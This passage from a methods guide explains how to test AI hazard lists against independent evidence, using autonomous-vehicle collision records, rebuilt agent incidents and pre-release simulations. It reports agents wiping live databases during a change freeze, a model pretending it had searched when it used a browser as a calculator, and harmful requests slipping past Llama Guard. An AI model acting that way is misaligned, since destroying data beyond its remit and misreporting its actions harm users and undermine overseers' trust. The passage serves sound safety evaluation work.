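| A scammer imitates the chatbot to get patients' bank details | Happened elsewhere: incident database | Often, if patients lose money | Warn patients and look for copies |
| Patients gradually stop seeking human help | Possible: expert list | Rarely | Survey patients now and again in a year |

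As with incidents, two entries should be grouped only if the same measure would prevent both harms. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry specify the situation in which harm could occur. They also note that none of their three sources includes users, affected communities or civil society groups, so the clinic should ask its patients what has gone wrong.

The clinic should name the sources for each entry, but it should not treat a larger number of sources as stronger evidence, because ten mentions may be copies of one original idea. It also should not rank hazards by their number of records, because that would put slow and private harms at the bottom.

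The labels should change as evidence arrives. If the survey finds patients who have stopped seeing their doctors because of the chatbot, the third entry's label becomes "happened here". If it finds none, the clinic should keep the entry and note the date and size of the survey.

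## Checking the findings against independent evidence

A list of hazards can be wrong about what causes harm, or whether harm is increasing, even when coders agree on every label and completeness estimates are high. To check the list, an investigator needs evidence that wasn't used to make it, such as a separate record of the same events, a reconstruction of an incident, later incidents, or what happens after a suspected cause is removed. The investigator should write down beforehand which results would count against the list, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards.

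### Comparing trends with an independent record

California's collision records are an unusually good check on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is built from news reports. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in the state must report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID. If the AIID is a good guide to trends, its monthly counts should rise and fall with the DMV's.

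The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because the press may take weeks to cover a collision, the team also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

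The AIID has so few incidents that even a random sample of collisions would have produced a correlation well below 1. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID included a random one in 15, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The real correlation is lower still, partly because the AIID data include incidents in other states and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

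The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", based on the number of incidents and its recent trend. The AIID and DMV series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062). The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the DMV series had no months labelled that way, so those months could not match. But the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

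Software that looks for lasting changes found five turning points in the DMV series and three in the AIID series. Both series had turning points in February 2021 and November 2024. The AIID series did not show the DMV turning points of April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, and it had one in October 2022 that the DMV series lacked.

It is unclear how many months the analysis covers. Abraham and colleagues give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but their percentages fit 85, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference. The appendix places October 2023 at position 57 in the series for the robotaxi company Cruise, which is correct if the count starts from zero in January 2019. A series of 85 months from that date would end in January 2026, 11 months after the incident data ends. If the software filled those 11 months with zeros, leaving them out would raise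 the agreement only to 13 of 74 months, or 18%, and kappa would still be below 0.1.

Adjusting for exposure doesn't establish the trend either. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incident counts. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

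The AIID therefore fails this check as a source of trends in autonomous-vehicle collisions. If records based on press reports don't show the trends in such a closely watched industry, they are unlikely to be more reliable for credit scoring or benefits software.

Investigators can still use the same records to identify hazards, because this takes only one good record, whereas a trend depends on all the missing incidents too. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. This report is enough to add "the car keeps moving after hitting someone" to a list of hazards, however many other collisions the press ignored. To check the list, an investigator could read a sample of DMV reports and see whether the list includes each kind of failure they describe. The list fails if it omits a kind of failure that recurs in the reports.

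Known facts can also show that a label is bad. Abraham and colleagues used one AIID field to measure severity, and none of their 75 incidents counted as severe, even though fatal crashes had occurred. They suspect the field describes regulatory or social impact instead of physical injury.

### Can experts recover the trend?

Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people can find the main changes in the AIID data even though software can't. They excluded Teslas, because a human supervises them, and focused on California. They picked out three events from the remaining reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They say they can identify two of the most important turning points from these events, presumably those of December 2021 and August 2023.

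This is weak evidence. The experts were the researchers themselves, who knew the industry's history and had the DMV data. Cruise's arrival came six months after the nearest turning point, and the 2016 incident happened before the period being compared. The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in incidents must come from changes in miles driven. That assumption rules out the rise in danger that a monitor is supposed to detect. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

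A fair test would use a field whose history the experts don't know. Half would receive the incident records, half would receive only general background, and all would commit to dates before seeing the official figures. If the first group did no better than the second, the incident records would not have helped.

### Rebuilding an incident as a test

An incident report usually names a cause, but a single event can't show whether the harm would have happened without that cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the causes named in reports about AI agents. It built two versions of each situation that differed only in the suspected cause, ran current models in both, and used a program to check for damage afterwards.

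The first check compared 253 reports with the most detailed sources available. Seventy-six needed correction, and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

One of the incidents they rebuilt was the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent. The report puts the loss down to a single database serving both the live site and the agent's development work. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a ban on changes. If the agent runs the project's tests to check its repair, the tests wipe 1,206 live records. In the control version, the same tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control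 sessions. The effect of the suspected cause is the difference between the two rates:

Effect = Harm rate with the cause − Harm rate without it

Here it is about 50 percentage points, which supports the report's explanation.

The team made 108 such rebuilds, covering 96 incidents. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. These results support the reports' explanations as a group, but many individual explanations remain unconfirmed. Only 32 rebuilds showed a statistically significant difference. Another 23 produced some harm, 51 produced none, and two had no usable control.

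The paper's headline figure, that 89% of the rebuilds reproduced the reported harm, is based on a much looser standard. A rebuild counts if any model, including older and weaker ones, caused harm even once. The figure also includes 16 rebuilds that reproduced the harm only after the team changed them, for example by adding a missing detail about the product.

A rebuild that fails to reproduce the harm doesn't prove that the report is wrong. If 15 sessions produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%. Twelve rebuilds never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the damaging step. Companies could make such tests easier by publishing the model's version, its instructions and the conversation before the accident.

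Rebuilding the Replit case confirms that a shared database is a hazard, but it can't show how often a particular product would cause the damage. When the team ran the case in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three sessions each. The result can also depend on which model builds the test. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred.

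Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. An entry on a hazard list should therefore describe the situation, such as tests that run on live data, not just the model involved.

Tests without a control show less than tests with one. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) used a language model to turn 13 education-related incidents into 65 harmful requests, more than half of them about cheating. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter meant to detect unsafe messages, missed about half of the requests. This shows a gap in the filters, but not whether the chatbots in the original incidents would fail again or why they failed.

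### Predicting later incidents

A list built from past incidents will fit those incidents. A harder test is to build the list from records from before a cut-off date, freeze it, and score it on later records.

Suppose a regulator uses chatbot incidents up to the end of 2025 to predict which hazards will appear in the records for 2026. The list names 20. The 2026 records show 16 hazards, of which 12 were on the list:

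| | Appeared in 2026 | Did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 12 | 8 |
| Not on the list | 4 | – |

*Recall* is the share of observed hazards that the list had predicted, which is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. Of the list's 20 predictions, 8 were false alarms, or 40%. The regulator needs both figures, because a list of every conceivable hazard would have perfect recall but many false alarms.

The regulator should also score a simple baseline, such as the 20 hazards with the most records in 2025. If the baseline predicts 13 of the 16, the carefully made list has failed, even though its score of 75% seems good. The regulator should also interpret false alarms with some caution, because a predicted hazard may have caused incidents that never reached the database.

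Checking categories against other incidents is too easy a test when the categories are broad. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, then looked at 23 incidents that their search had missed. All 23 fitted the existing categories. But one of these, "boundary violation", is very broad, and the 23 were not later incidents, so the result doesn't show that the categories can predict new hazards.

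No published study seems to have built a hazard list from AI incidents before a cut-off date and then checked which harms followed. The nearest is probably *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which trained a tool to suggest past incidents relevant to a new product. The training data were products and incidents up to October 2024, and the test covered 150 products from the next 20 months. GPT-4o judged the tool's suggestion more relevant than that of a simple text comparison for 85% of the products. But GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, and nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harm.

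*LITMUS* (2026) rewrites AIID incidents as if they had not yet happened and scores whether software predicts the risk. To measure false alarms, it adds 120 invented cases in which the risk doesn't apply, such as discrimination by a system that helps a car change lanes. Cases this easy will probably make the false alarm rate look too low. A language model's training data may also include reports of the real incidents, so its correct answers could come from those reports instead of from prediction. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in blockchain programs, reduces this problem by using 22 incidents that happened after mid-February 2026.

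Companies can run a stronger test with their own logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then did the same for the newer model's real conversations after its release. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its predictions before looking at the real results.

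An audit after release found no important kind of misbehaviour missing from the list. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Predictions of the rates themselves were less reliable. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The same grader measured both the predictions and the results, so the test can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader misses.

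### Removing the suspected cause

If a factor causes harm, removing it should reduce the harm. Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, and in the DMV records its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the risk measure that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the AIID was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, and they attribute it to a surge in press coverage. Someone who relied only on the AIID could have concluded that the suspension had not reduced the harm.

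The DMV figures show that the suspension worked, but not why Cruise's cars had been crashing. Taking the cars off the road removed the exposure, so collisions would have fallen whatever the cause. To test whether a particular fault was responsible, the company would have had to fix it, keep the cars driving, and compare collisions per mile before and after the fix.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a group that the change didn't affect, because rates vary for other reasons too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of the variation during a model's use.

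Suppose a company strengthens its chatbot's safeguards in long conversations, and the share of those conversations with a dangerous reply falls from 1% to 0.4%. Over the same weeks, the share falls from 0.1% to 0.08% in short conversations, which still have the old safeguards. Something else apparently reduced dangerous replies by a fifth, which would have brought the share in long conversations down to 0.8%. The new safeguards then account for the fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, if other influences reduced both shares by the same proportion. The company could avoid that assumption by giving the new safeguards to a random half of its users first. The safeguards would fail the check if dangerous replies fell just as much in the other half.

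Developers can test some changes on reconstructed incidents before anyone is at risk. Wang, Alam and colleagues took cases in which a model had repeatedly caused harm and added a warning after each tool result the agent received. The warning named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. The five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions without the warning. When it was added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%.

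As a control, the researchers also tried a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. Harm remained between 83% and 98%, so the content of the warning, rather than the interruption, reduced the harm. In practice, someone must already know about the hazard to write such a warning.

A safeguard can also prevent harm by keeping the agent from finishing useful work. When a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, none of the models caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only seven of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. A company should measure completed work alongside harm, because users may switch off a safeguard that slows them down too much.

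### Matching the check to the claim

| Claim | Check it needs | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| This hazard exists | One case confirmed by a detailed, first-hand source | The source contradicts the report |
| Harm is becoming more common | An independent record and a measure of exposure | The independent rate is flat or falling |
| This condition makes harm more likely | A rebuilt incident with a control | Harm is just as common without the condition |
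| The list covers what will happen next | Scoring on later incidents | A simple rival list does as well |
| This safeguard reduces harm in use | A product change with a comparison group | Harm falls just as much without the safeguard |

A list that passes these checks will still need revision as systems and their uses change. One sign that it needs revision is a growing share of incidents that coders file under "other". But coders may instead put a new hazard in the nearest existing category, so someone should occasionally label a sample of incidents without using the list.

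*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, checked its ten fixed categories against 100 mentions of AI risk. A model that had not seen the categories produced 107 different labels for these mentions, which the researchers merged into eight themes. None of the themes pointed to a missing category. But four of the ten categories didn't appear in the sample, so the check couldn't test them.

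Changes in the products on offer can give an earlier warning, because they are visible before anyone is hurt. In the product data that Tang and colleagues used, autonomous agents made up 1% of AI products up to October 2024 and 18% of those added over the next 20 months. A hazard list based on the earlier products would need new entries for what agents can delete, buy or send.

New models can also make an entry out of date. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, caused no harm in five cases that at least four earlier models had failed. Such entries should stay on the list with a note of which models failed, because some companies will still use the older ones. Running the full set of rebuilt incidents on another model costs between $0.54 and $47, so developers can afford to repeat the tests before every release.
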